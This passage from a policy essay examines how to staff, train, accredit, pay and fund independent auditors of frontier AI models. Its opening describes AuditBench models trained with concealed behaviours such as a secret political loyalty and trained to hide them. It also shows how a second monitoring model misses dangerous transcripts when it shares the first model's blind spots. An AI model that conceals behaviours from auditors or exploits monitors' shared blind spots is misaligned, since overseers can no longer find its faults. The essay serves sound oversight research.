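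*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a harder test made up of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, that direct questions don't reveal. Some tools that produced useful clues on their own did not help an investigator agent identify the behaviour. The agent's success also varied greatly depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models and trained them to hide it. An auditor of a commercial model can't know in advance whether its faults will be easy to find.

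Agents have improved since 2025, so the early success rates may understate what they can do now. The Hugging Face inquiry is more recent, and its investigators worked with real evidence. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. He also said that researchers lack good ways to oversee many AI agents working together, a problem that an audit using hundreds of agents would face.

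A second model can check the first, but the benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose the first model misses ten of 100 dangerous transcripts and the second would normally catch nine in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model should catch nine of those ten, leaving one undetected. If both models overlook five of the ten for the same reason, at least those five will go undetected. Models from the same developer are more likely to share mistakes like these.

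People can measure the software's error rate by hiding known faults among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. An experienced investigator has to invent these faults, because if they are too obvious the software will score well and still miss subtler ones. Two such investigators with good software might do the work of ten people. Beginners using the same software might not know when it was wrong, even if there were ten of them.

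### Lenient auditors

More auditors would help little if developers could choose the most lenient one. The policy analyst Keller Scholl makes this objection in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, responding to a plan from Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit. Under the plan, a government would set safety standards and license private independent verification organisations (IVOs), which could lose their licences if they failed to uphold the standards. Developers could volunteer for certification by an IVO and receive partial protection from lawsuits in return.

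Scholl compares IVOs with the agencies that rated packages of American home loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that sold the packages paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's judgement could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to loans that later failed. They would have lost customers immediately if they had been strict, while the penalties for being lenient came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival.

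A larger market of auditors can make the problem worse. Suppose each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe model, independently of the others. A developer that can try five auditors has a 67 per cent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten, the chance is 89 per cent.

If the government assigned one auditor at random and the developer had to accept the result, the chance would fall back to 20 per cent. Scholl points out that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs invent better tests. That loss seems acceptable when the main purpose is to stop unsafe models, and a government could reward better tests in other ways.

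Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because she could die in a fire. A company that buys an AI model may care more about its features than about harm to strangers, and might even prefer a developer with a lenient auditor.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, recognises the danger of auditors depending on developers for revenue. He told CNBC that without government oversight they could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in developers' favour. His solution is licensing, which gives an IVO something to lose if it is too lenient. Scholl's response to this kind of argument is that the rating agencies had government certification too. He adds that the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

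The threat to withdraw a licence works only if the government notices bad audits before they cause a disaster. It could catch them by repeating a random sample of audits with its own staff. If private firms carried out 60 audits a year and the government repeated one in ten, its staff would have to complete six full audits a year and be skilled enough to find what the private auditors had missed.

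## Training and accrediting new specialists

A government that wants to repeat private firms' audits needs experienced staff, and most people with that experience already work for evaluators or developers. More specialists can come from universities, related professions, and beginners who learn on audit teams. Accreditation, which formally recognises that someone is competent to audit, can give people a reason to train and help employers find qualified auditors, but it does not itself train anyone.

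Few programmes for AI specialists have published results, so several entries in the table are estimates.

| Route | Time to first useful work | Trainers needed | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship for a degree | Two or three years | University lecturers and very few working auditors | More than 90 per cent placement in a similar cybersecurity scheme |
| Research fellowship | About three months | One part-time mentor for a few fellows | Most fellows stay in the field, though many were already keen to |
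| Apprenticeship in an audit team | Weeks for a routine test, a year or more to lead an audit | Perhaps half of one senior auditor's time per beginner at first | Common in British firms, but without published results |
| Retraining | Days for a course, months for supervised work | One teacher per class, then a supervisor on the first audits | Several exams, but little evidence that people who pass audit better |
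| Accreditation | Immediate for people who are already competent | Senior auditors to write and mark the tests | None yet for frontier AI auditors |

### Courses, fellowships and NTIA's recommendations

MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months. It says roughly four in five of its former fellows now work in AI safety. Applicants are already interested in the subject, so some of them would have entered the field without the fellowship.

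Universities can teach far more people. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, published recommendations on holding AI developers to account. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reports that many of the people and organisations it consulted thought there were too few workers to evaluate AI systems. NTIA favoured federal support for education, research, prizes, datasets and compute. It also wanted the government to hire its own evaluators, who could step in if private auditors did poor work.

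NTIA proposed training students of statistics, computer science, engineering and perhaps the humanities in AI assurance, including how to consult the communities that an AI system affects. It said demand from employers could persuade students that this was a viable career.

NTIA could recommend this spending but could not order it. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. His administration then told agencies to review and rescind policies that might hold back American competitiveness (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, *Going pro?*, 2025). Some of what NTIA supported survived, including CAISI's testing of models for the government and a pilot scheme that gives researchers data and compute. The proposal to train students for audit work does not seem to have become a federal programme of its own.

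### The CyberCorps scholarship

The United States already pays for some cybersecurity students' education in return for public service. The CyberCorps scholarship, which the National Science Foundation has funded since 2001, covers up to three years of tuition and pays a yearly stipend of about $27,000 to undergraduates and $37,000 to graduate students. After graduating, recipients have to work for a government body for as long as the scholarship lasted.

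CyberCorps had supported more than 4,000 students by the early 2020s, and officials have reported that over 90 per cent of graduates found qualifying jobs. This is good evidence that students will accept public service in exchange for a degree, even when private employers pay more.

However, a placement rate counts only the first job. In 2017 Congress told the foundation to publish information on how long graduates stay in public service, but there is still much less evidence on this than on placement. Suppose two schemes each place 95 of their 100 scholars in government jobs, and all 95 complete two years' service. In the first scheme, a fifth of those remaining leave in each of the next three years, so 49 are still in government after five years. In the second, a third leave each year, so only 28 are.

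The scheme also depends on agencies having jobs to offer. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most civilian federal hiring. CyberCorps graduates normally have 18 months to find a qualifying job before their scholarship becomes a loan, so the freeze left some facing large debts. An AI scholarship could leave its graduates in the same position unless agencies had funded posts for them.

A two-year master's degree would also do little for audits that start soon. A student who began one in September 2027 would graduate in mid-2029, more than a year after Illinois's annual audits begin, and might then wait months for a security clearance. But university lecturers would do most of the teaching, so working auditors could keep auditing.

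### Apprenticeship in audit teams

Most AI auditors in Britain learn from their employers. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, found in research for the UK government that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive and offer little of practical use.

Brundage and colleagues also want people to learn on the job, in teams drawn from several organisations. A large professional services firm could work with a small AI evaluation group and a biosecurity specialist under one lead auditor, through subcontracts or as a consortium. A compliance auditor in such a team could see first-hand why an evaluator distrusts a test result, which is hard to learn from a textbook.

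Brundage and colleagues warn that in mixed teams, each organisation may assume that another has checked something, standards may differ, and conflicts of interest become harder to manage. A beginner who belongs to one organisation but takes instructions from another may also find that nobody feels responsible for teaching her.

Teaching takes senior staff away from audits. Suppose a team of six senior auditors takes on four beginners. Each senior has 22 productive weeks in half a year, or 132 in total. At first, each beginner takes up half of one senior's time and does a tenth of a senior's work. The table uses invented figures to follow the team for two years. Output is in senior-weeks, the work a senior auditor does in a week.

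| Period | Senior time spent on each beginner | Work done by each beginner, compared with a senior | Team output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before hiring | – | – | 132 |
| Months 1–6 | 50% | 10% | 97 |
| Months 7–12 | 30% | 30% | 132 |
| Months 13–18 | 20% | 50% | 158 |
| Months 19–24 | 10% | 70% | 185 |

Output falls by about a quarter in the first six months. The team takes about 19 months to make up the lost work, or about 23 months if two of the beginners leave after a year. Hiring eight beginners at once would cut output in the first six months to 62 senior-weeks, less than half the original output.

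The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a date set by law. On these figures, beginners hired a year earlier would start to raise the team's output by then, while those hired in January 2028 would reduce it for the first six months of the audits.

A class can take over some of the seniors' teaching. If an outside teacher covered basics such as statistics and how to keep evidence, and this cut supervision in the first six months from 50 to 30 per cent of a senior's time, output would fall only to 114. The seniors could then spend their teaching time on judgement, which beginners learn best from real evidence.

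### Retraining and what the certificates test

People who already work as auditors, security testers or researchers need less teaching than students do. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, suggest that governments fund training programmes and that firms retrain their existing auditors. They add that this depends on first agreeing standards and methods for AI audits. A firm can't teach its staff to judge whether a system passes an audit until it is settled what auditors should examine and what counts as a pass.

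Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers as an especially promising source of auditors. Many graduate students and postdoctoral researchers already have the technical skills and could use the extra income and experience. With additional training, they could join audits part time. Brundage and colleagues doubt that the profession can find enough disinterested auditors quickly without them.

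Practising professionals can already earn several certificates. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers one in AI governance, and ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, offers one in AI audit. Several training companies run lead auditor courses for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

| Certificate | Who can take it | What it tests |
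|---|---|---|
| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | Anyone | Multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern its development and use |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | People who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification | Multiple-choice questions on AI governance and risk, the running of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques |
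| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Varies by provider, usually after a course of about five days | How to plan and conduct an audit of an organisation's AI management system |

Some certificates are more specialised. NTIA reports that ForHumanity, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, helped develop a certificate that trains auditors to look for ways an AI system could harm people with disabilities. Faveri and colleagues also mention a certificate programme from an association of algorithm auditors.

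The three qualifications in the table could help a compliance auditor review a developer's procedures. None of them requires a candidate to get a dangerous answer out of a model or discover that it is hiding an ability. Model testing makes up most of the work in a frontier audit, according to the expert estimates, and a newly qualified auditor would still need months of supervised practice before an employer could trust her to do it.

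Companies can also sell assessments of AI products before anyone has agreed what the assessors need to know. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three such services in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests whether applications such as chatbots give correct and consistent answers, but a good result doesn't certify the skill of the person who did the testing.

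### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for making AI assurance a recognised profession. The government found that firms had difficulty finding and keeping skilled staff, and that nobody had established which combination of skills the work required. The quality of existing certificates was hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

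According to the Alan Turing Institute's research, governance auditors rely more on leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Official descriptions of other occupations included many of these skills, but did not list the combination an AI auditor needs. Newcomers had no clear and accessible way into the job.

To improve quality, the government considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals.

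Certifying AI assurance processes looked slow and expensive. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity scheme, took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. AI assurance firms also combine different processes to suit each client. The government worried that certifying a process could imply agreement on best practice where there was none, and make it harder for firms to change their methods later.

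It was also difficult to accredit firms, because their services varied too much for one set of requirements and few suitable standards existed. UKAS was running an accreditation pilot, but only for organisations that certify other companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001.

Professional standards for individuals could run into the same problems, since an examiner also needs to know what good practice is. The government accepted that a regulated professional body would be premature, and planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required. This order makes sense because statistics, interviewing and evidence handling change more slowly than methods for testing AI models.

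The government took nine months after publishing the roadmap to launch the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, in June 2026. BCS, the British professional body for IT, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium will run for an initial year. The other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute.

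BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a consortium's five strands of work. The consortium will write a skills and competencies framework, and a code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it. It will also map the information assurance firms need from clients, recommend data standards that work internationally, and plan the profession's longer-term growth. As part of that planning, it will choose between certification, which usually follows training and an exam, and registration, which assesses a person's existing skills and experience.

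Professional certification would come later. techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, expects it to begin with AI auditing (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). techUK says that people in the field are "largely piecing it together themselves". It had already planned workshops for May 2026 to discuss the roadmap, including one on skills (*Supporting the DSIT Trusted Third Party Assurance Roadmap*).

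By late 2026 the government had set up the organisations it needed, but they had not finished the main documents.

| Promise in the roadmap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to build the profession | Launched in June 2026 |
| Voluntary code of ethics | In preparation |
| Skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
| Map of the information auditors need | In preparation |
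| £11 million innovation fund, due to open in spring 2026 | Still preparing to open in September, though the National Physical Laboratory had launched a related Centre for AI Measurement |
| Professional certification | Not started |

techUK's *One year on*, an announcement for a meeting on 28 September, still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. On 1 December, techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway" but named no finished code or framework. The consortium is still within its own timetable, since its first year ends in June 2027. Even so, employers will by then have waited nearly two years for a description of the skills they should look for, and certification will take longer.

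The consortium's founding members are strong in standards, measurement and professional ethics, but none mainly tests frontier models. The framework may therefore be better suited to checking a hospital's AI system than to looking for deception in an unreleased model. The consortium could reduce this risk by asking evaluators to write and try out the parts on testing frontier models.

### Accreditation in tiers

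Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation specifically for frontier auditors. A basic qualification would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in subjects such as dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation by employing enough qualified people and managing the quality of their work. A nonprofit oversight body, with standards approved by government, could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did bad work.

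People without accreditation could still fill limited roles such as technical analysis. A biologist might spend a month questioning a model about dangerous viruses while an accredited lead auditor decided what the findings meant for the company's safety claims. The biologist would gain experience, and auditors could use her expertise while she studied for the accreditation exam.

This would reduce the number of people who need full accreditation before audits can begin. In the earlier estimate based on Apollo Research's pilot, six developers needed 12 teams of six people. If each team had one accredited leader, audits could begin with 12 accredited people, and the other 60 could work under them.

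However, a lead auditor has to understand the specialists' work well enough to challenge it. If she signs off on whatever the biologist tells her, her accreditation adds little. The limited roles also need clear boundaries, because a busy lead auditor may gradually leave an unaccredited colleague to make the judgements that accreditation was supposed to cover.

### The dispute over credentials

Credentials are most useful to buyers who can't judge an auditor's work themselves. A hospital that wants its AI system checked may have nobody who can tell a good test from a bad one, so a trusted qualification would save it from relying on an auditor's sales pitch. Professional membership can also make people answerable for their conduct. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), one contributor suggests a chartered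 institute for AI assurance could help with this.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who supported accreditation but did not expect it to solve every problem. They broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each, how to apply it, and who should issue the certificates. Some also thought that standards restrict what auditors examine. An exam based on those standards could teach new auditors to overlook whatever the standards leave out.

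Groves and colleagues recommend modular certification with separate tracks for different specialisms. A biosecurity expert would not have to study financial regulation, and the certifying body could revise the model-testing track every year without changing the others. But each track needs experts to write and mark its exam, and a field with few senior evaluators can staff only a few tracks.

NTIA warned that strict or highly concentrated credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. ISACA's certificate, for example, requires a recognised audit or accounting qualification, so a machine-learning researcher who has found hidden behaviour in several models can't obtain it on that experience alone. That requirement is reasonable for a certificate aimed at auditors, but a law that made the certificate mandatory for all AI audits would exclude some of the best model testers.

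Credentials can also be too lenient. Faveri and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, because certificate providers earn money by attracting candidates and can do so by offering quicker, cheaper courses. They want governments to set minimum requirements for training and certification.

Raising the minimum standard for accreditation can make the certificate more reliable, but it also excludes some good auditors. Suppose 100 people apply and 40 of them would make good auditors. An easy exam passes 38 of the 40 along with 30 of the others, so only 56 per cent of the people who pass are good. A harder exam passes 24 good candidates and six others. Buyers can trust this certificate more, since 80 per cent of holders are good, but the profession gains 14 fewer good auditors. Limited roles for people without accreditation would let it still use some of the good candidates who fail.

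Better exams could improve both figures. Multiple-choice questions reward people who remember rules and work well under time pressure, whereas an auditor has to notice what is missing from the evidence. Researchers have already built models with hidden faults to test AI auditing agents, and examiners could use similar models to test people. A candidate could be given ten models, each equally likely to be faulty or sound, and asked which were faulty. Someone who guessed would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting eight or more right. Examiners could also ask candidates to explain each fault. They would have to keep building new models, because candidates would soon share the answers.

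Accrediting bodies could also check whether certificate holders do better work. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a separate auditor repeat some completed audits with equivalent access. But auditors who took the same course may agree because they make the same mistakes. A fairer test would compare people with and without a certificate on cases where the examiners already know the answer. NTIA suggests that openness about methods may be the most important check on quality. Until somebody runs such a test, buyers therefore have good reason to ask auditors how they reached their conclusions, whatever certificates they hold.

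## Pay, careers and keeping specialists independent

Frontier developers recruit from the small group of people who check them, and they pay more than anyone else. They may offer jobs to evaluators who impress them but not to those who embarrass them. Higher pay would make evaluators less tempted to leave, but developers can most easily afford it.

### Salaries at evaluators and developers

Britain's AI Security Institute seeks researchers to attack the software that developers use to catch misbehaving AI agents, according to its September 2026 advertisement, *Control Red Team*. Most offers at the institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Its American counterpart, CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, offers between $121,785 and $197,200 for similar work in *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026).

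The table compares these offers with pay for research posts elsewhere, converting pounds at $1.33. The figures for the EU's AI Office and the developers are approximate.

| Employer | Date | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | From roughly €50,000, plus allowances |
| UK AI Security Institute | September 2026 | $86,000–$193,000 |
| CAISI | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
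| METR | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, safety research | 2025 | Commonly $300,000–$500,000, plus shares |

METR's lowest salary is about 45 per cent higher than CAISI's highest. Differences in seniority and the high cost of living near San Francisco are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Share awards increase AI developers' lead in pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, though a few very large awards may have raised the average. Pensions make up a little of the difference, as the British institute contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

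CAISI advertised its security post and a post testing frontier models under a special power to hire directly in occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". Direct hiring is quicker, but it doesn't raise the legal ceiling on ordinary federal salaries, which was $197,200 in 2026. Some of the shortage may exist because qualified people won't work for less than that.

### How long specialists stay

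An organisation that needs 100 specialists has to hire 50 a year if they stay for two years on average, but only 20 if they stay for five. Short stays also leave it with less experienced staff. If people take a year to learn to lead an audit, 50 of the 100 can lead one when the average stay is two years, compared with 80 when it is five.

No major evaluator seems to publish its staff turnover. The nearest British figures are for chief digital officers. *Letter from the Director for Digital Strategy and Assurance of the Department* (Wang, 2025), sent to a parliamentary committee, gives their median tenure in 24 central government roles as 3.6 years, compared with a civil service average of 2.5 years. These are managers, not AI researchers, but the figures suggest that senior technical staff don't always leave government quickly. A body of 100 people would need about 28 hires a year if staff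 stayed for 3.6 years, and 40 if they stayed for 2.5.

Individual careers give some idea of where evaluators go. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak worked for the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni for Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026. Peter Wallich, who advised the institute on AI risk, went to the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He still mentors safety researchers in the UK and the US. The AI Security Institute's careers page also names a former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a former research director, Yarin Gal.

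People also move to evaluators. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the institute, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. These examples show that some specialists accept lower pay for this work, though a few well-known people are not enough to establish a turnover rate.

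### Special pay

The British institute pays above the civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 of the £145,000 total, or about half.

However, Jobijoba's spring 2025 advertisement, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, already listed a top package of £145,000. The base salary has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. This benefits staff slightly, because pension contributions depend on the base salary, but their pay before tax is the same. If prices rose by 4 per cent in that time, the package lost about £5,600 in buying power.

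Financial supervision offers some evidence that better pay keeps staff. About a third of the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, left between 1998 and 2000. Congress let the SEC pay more from 2002, and departures fell. Higher pay was not the only cause, because the technology boom had ended and private employers were hiring less.

Badly targeted bonuses can waste money. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spent about $138 million on retention bonuses for cybersecurity staff between 2020 and 2024, and a government inspector found that many of the people paid had jobs that did not qualify. A small AI institute could more easily identify the few people whose departure would stop its work.

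If raising pay by £20,000 a year for each of 100 specialists extended their average stay from two years to five, the institute would spend £2 million more on pay each year but need 30 fewer hires. If each hire cost £50,000 in recruitment, vetting and colleagues' time, that would save £1.5 million a year. The institute would also have 30 more people able to lead audits. But £20,000 may not persuade somebody to stay if a developer offers several hundred thousand more.

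### Fixed terms and secondments

A government can also accept that specialists will leave and make it easy for them to come back. The SEC takes on experienced accountants for two-year fellowships, and many then return to accounting firms. The firms get back someone who understands the regulator, and the SEC gets skills it might not be able to afford permanently. An AI institute could recruit researchers in the same way if universities or companies kept their jobs open.

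A fixed term without a way to return is less attractive. The EU's AI Office recruited many of its first technical specialists as contract staff, who can normally work for the European Commission for no more than six years. Six years is longer than many technology workers stay in a job, but the limit pushes out people who want to make a career there.

Secondments let people work for an evaluator while remaining employed elsewhere. Computer Weekly reported a plan by Britain's technology department to bring in outside experts for a year. If a secondee takes six months to become useful, a one-year posting gives the department six months of useful work, while a two-year posting would give it 18 months.

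Universities are safer partners than frontier developers. American law lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time, and the agencies can extend this to four. CAISI also recruits guest researchers and works with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. NIST has another scheme that places university researchers in its projects. One post, *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)*, pays $60,000 to $120,000. That salary may suit someone who wants an academic career, but not an engineer considering a job at OpenAI.

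An employee on secondment from a developer would know how companies train frontier models, but she would expect to return to her employer. She could help audit a rival only if the rival trusted her with its secrets, which seems unlikely. She would be more useful for designing general tests or training other evaluators.

### A reserve for emergencies

A reserve would let a government call on specialists after a serious incident without employing them all year. Nobody seems to have built one for AI, but the EU has a cybersecurity reserve of private companies under contract to help with large attacks. If no attack requires the companies, the EU can have them spend the time it has paid for on preparation, such as testing hospitals' defences, so they have regular work between attacks.

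An AI reserve should be larger than the team it has to supply. Suppose it has 40 people with security clearance. If ten work for the developer under investigation and a third of the others can't get leave, 20 remain. In six weeks they could provide 120 person-weeks of work, nearly enough for two investigations that need 65 each. Training all 40 people for two weeks a year would take 80 person-weeks, which is less than two full-time jobs.

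However, the reserve would not add specialists to the profession. An academic who joined an investigation would stop teaching for six weeks, and an evaluator from METR would leave an audit. Members would also need clearance before an emergency, because getting it can take months.

### Compute and time for research

Many researchers want interesting problems and the freedom to publish as well as money. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same biologist, so that differences in scientists' other prospects wouldn't skew the results, and found that employers who let scientists publish offered about a quarter less pay.

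A researcher who gave up a quarter of a $400,000 salary at an AI developer for the freedom to publish would need $300,000, which METR can match but the British and American institutes can't. That freedom could help governments keep some researchers, but it is unlikely to make up for the whole difference in pay.

The British institute offers five days a year for learning, money for conferences, ample compute and early access to several developers' models. This last benefit is unusual, since a researcher at one developer rarely gets to study its rivals' unreleased models. Governments could also give universities and nonprofits access to the same computers, so that researchers could change employers without abandoning their experiments.

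CAISI may not have enough money for compute. The Indian Express reports that CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, while Britain has backed its institute with £360 million since 2023. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 employees if each cost $250,000, leaving nothing for compute.

### The revolving door

Critics call it a revolving door when people move repeatedly between a regulator and the companies it regulates. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may go easy on it, or she may try to impress it by finding serious faults. Studies of other professions support both possibilities.

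deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 lawyers who had worked on the SEC's accounting cases. Overall, the prospect of a private job seemed to make them more aggressive, perhaps because winning cases showed off their skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found the opposite among American patent examiners, who approved more applications from law firms that later hired them.

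Evaluators, like the patent examiners, may hope to join a company whose work they assess. A developer's safety team may want people who find faults, but the company's managers may not want someone who publishes them just before a product launch.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving in either direction between a developer and an auditor. The wait can protect an audit's independence, but it can also make the job less attractive. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared utility commissioners in American states with and without such restrictions. Commissioners in states with restrictions were less likely to move to private employers, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result is a warning for a profession that already struggles to recruit.

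Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year and could move to a developer for $600,000 a year after two years. If she must wait a third year at her current salary, she loses $300,000, or $150,000 for each of the two years she served. A candidate who plans ahead might see that as a 50 per cent pay cut.

Employers could reduce the loss by paying people while they wait. If a body has 100 staff who each stay five years, 20 leave each year, and giving each of them six months' pay would cost $3 million a year at this salary. If staff stay only two years, 50 leave each year and the cost would be $7.5 million.

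A narrower restriction would also put off fewer recruits. For one year after a senior bank examiner leaves her job, American law bars her from working for a bank she recently supervised, but lets her join other banks. An AI evaluator assigned to Anthropic could likewise be free to join Google.

Accounting rules sometimes restrict the audit firm as well. If a member of an American audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found that companies with former partners of their audit firm in senior positions made more unexplained accounting adjustments, which can make profits look better than they are. A similar study a year later found no such problem among a wider group of former auditors.

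This rule would be hard to copy while there are so few evaluators. If one of METR's six residents at Anthropic took a senior job there, Anthropic would go a year without the only evaluator that has employee-like access. Removing only that person's former colleagues from the audit would do less damage.

Specialists who leave a developer to become evaluators may still own shares in it. Suppose one of them holds $2 million of these shares and finds a fault that would reduce their value by 5 per cent if it became public. Publishing it would cost her $100,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

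Brundage and colleagues would apply that rule strictly only to lead auditors, because excluding everybody with shares could leave too few qualified people. Others would have to disclose their holdings, which former employees often can't sell quickly because many developers are private companies. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that people who left a developer recently could do narrow technical work under someone else's leadership. This would preserve scarce skills, provided that the lead auditor actually directs the work. They suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that improved results in financial auditing.

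### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators who depend on a developer's money or access may hesitate to criticise it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

An audited company can pay quickly and generously. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million that METR raised in six months. That could create many jobs, but they would depend on a few clients.

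Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get 16.7 per cent of its income from each. It would need to earn more than 40 per cent of its income from other work to bring each developer's share below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. Other work, such as testing hospital or bank systems, would also help a firm keep its staff if one developer ended its contract.

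Other business with the same developer creates a different problem. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They also opposed any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture, the evaluator Anthropic picked, had agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use Anthropic's models. By the letter's standard, Accenture's independence is doubtful even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings.

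Anthropic regards direct payment as temporary. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and Anthropic wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

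**A pooled levy** would collect money from all developers and let an independent body distribute it, so an evaluator could displease a developer and still keep her salary. A levy of 0.1 per cent on annual industry revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. At $600,000 per evaluator, including compute, that would pay for about 165 people, more than twice the 72 needed for the full teams in the estimate based on Apollo Research's pilot.

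Developers must not be able to choose who receives the money they contribute. American banks used to have some say in which federal regulator supervised them, and the regulators were funded by fees from those banks. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was close to failure when Bank of America bought it in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. A compulsory levy with one distributing body would avoid that kind of competition for fees.

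**Government funding** ends evaluators' financial dependence on developers but makes them dependent on ministers and budgets. Computer Weekly reported in 2026 that Britain's new government planned to abolish the technology department that houses the AI Security Institute. The institute might do just as well in another department, but uncertainty about an employer's future can make a developer's job offer more attractive. Governments can make evaluators' jobs more secure by funding posts for several years and protecting staff from dismissal over unwelcome findings.

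**Philanthropy** funds METR, which says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donations can also end suddenly. METR's $71 million may give its employees several secure years, but other evaluators can't plan their employees' careers around the hope of a similar gift.

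Specialists depend on AI companies for access as well as money. Reuters reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, so SecureBio could have a reason to please the company even if somebody else paid its staff.

METR has stronger protection in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). But Anthropic still decides which organisations reach that tier, and a levy alone would not change that.

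### Lawsuits against auditors

An auditor can face a lawsuit for being too lenient or too strict. People harmed by a model might sue the firm that called it safe, and a developer might sue over a critical report that lowered its share price. Evaluators are much smaller than developers, and one large claim could bankrupt an evaluator.

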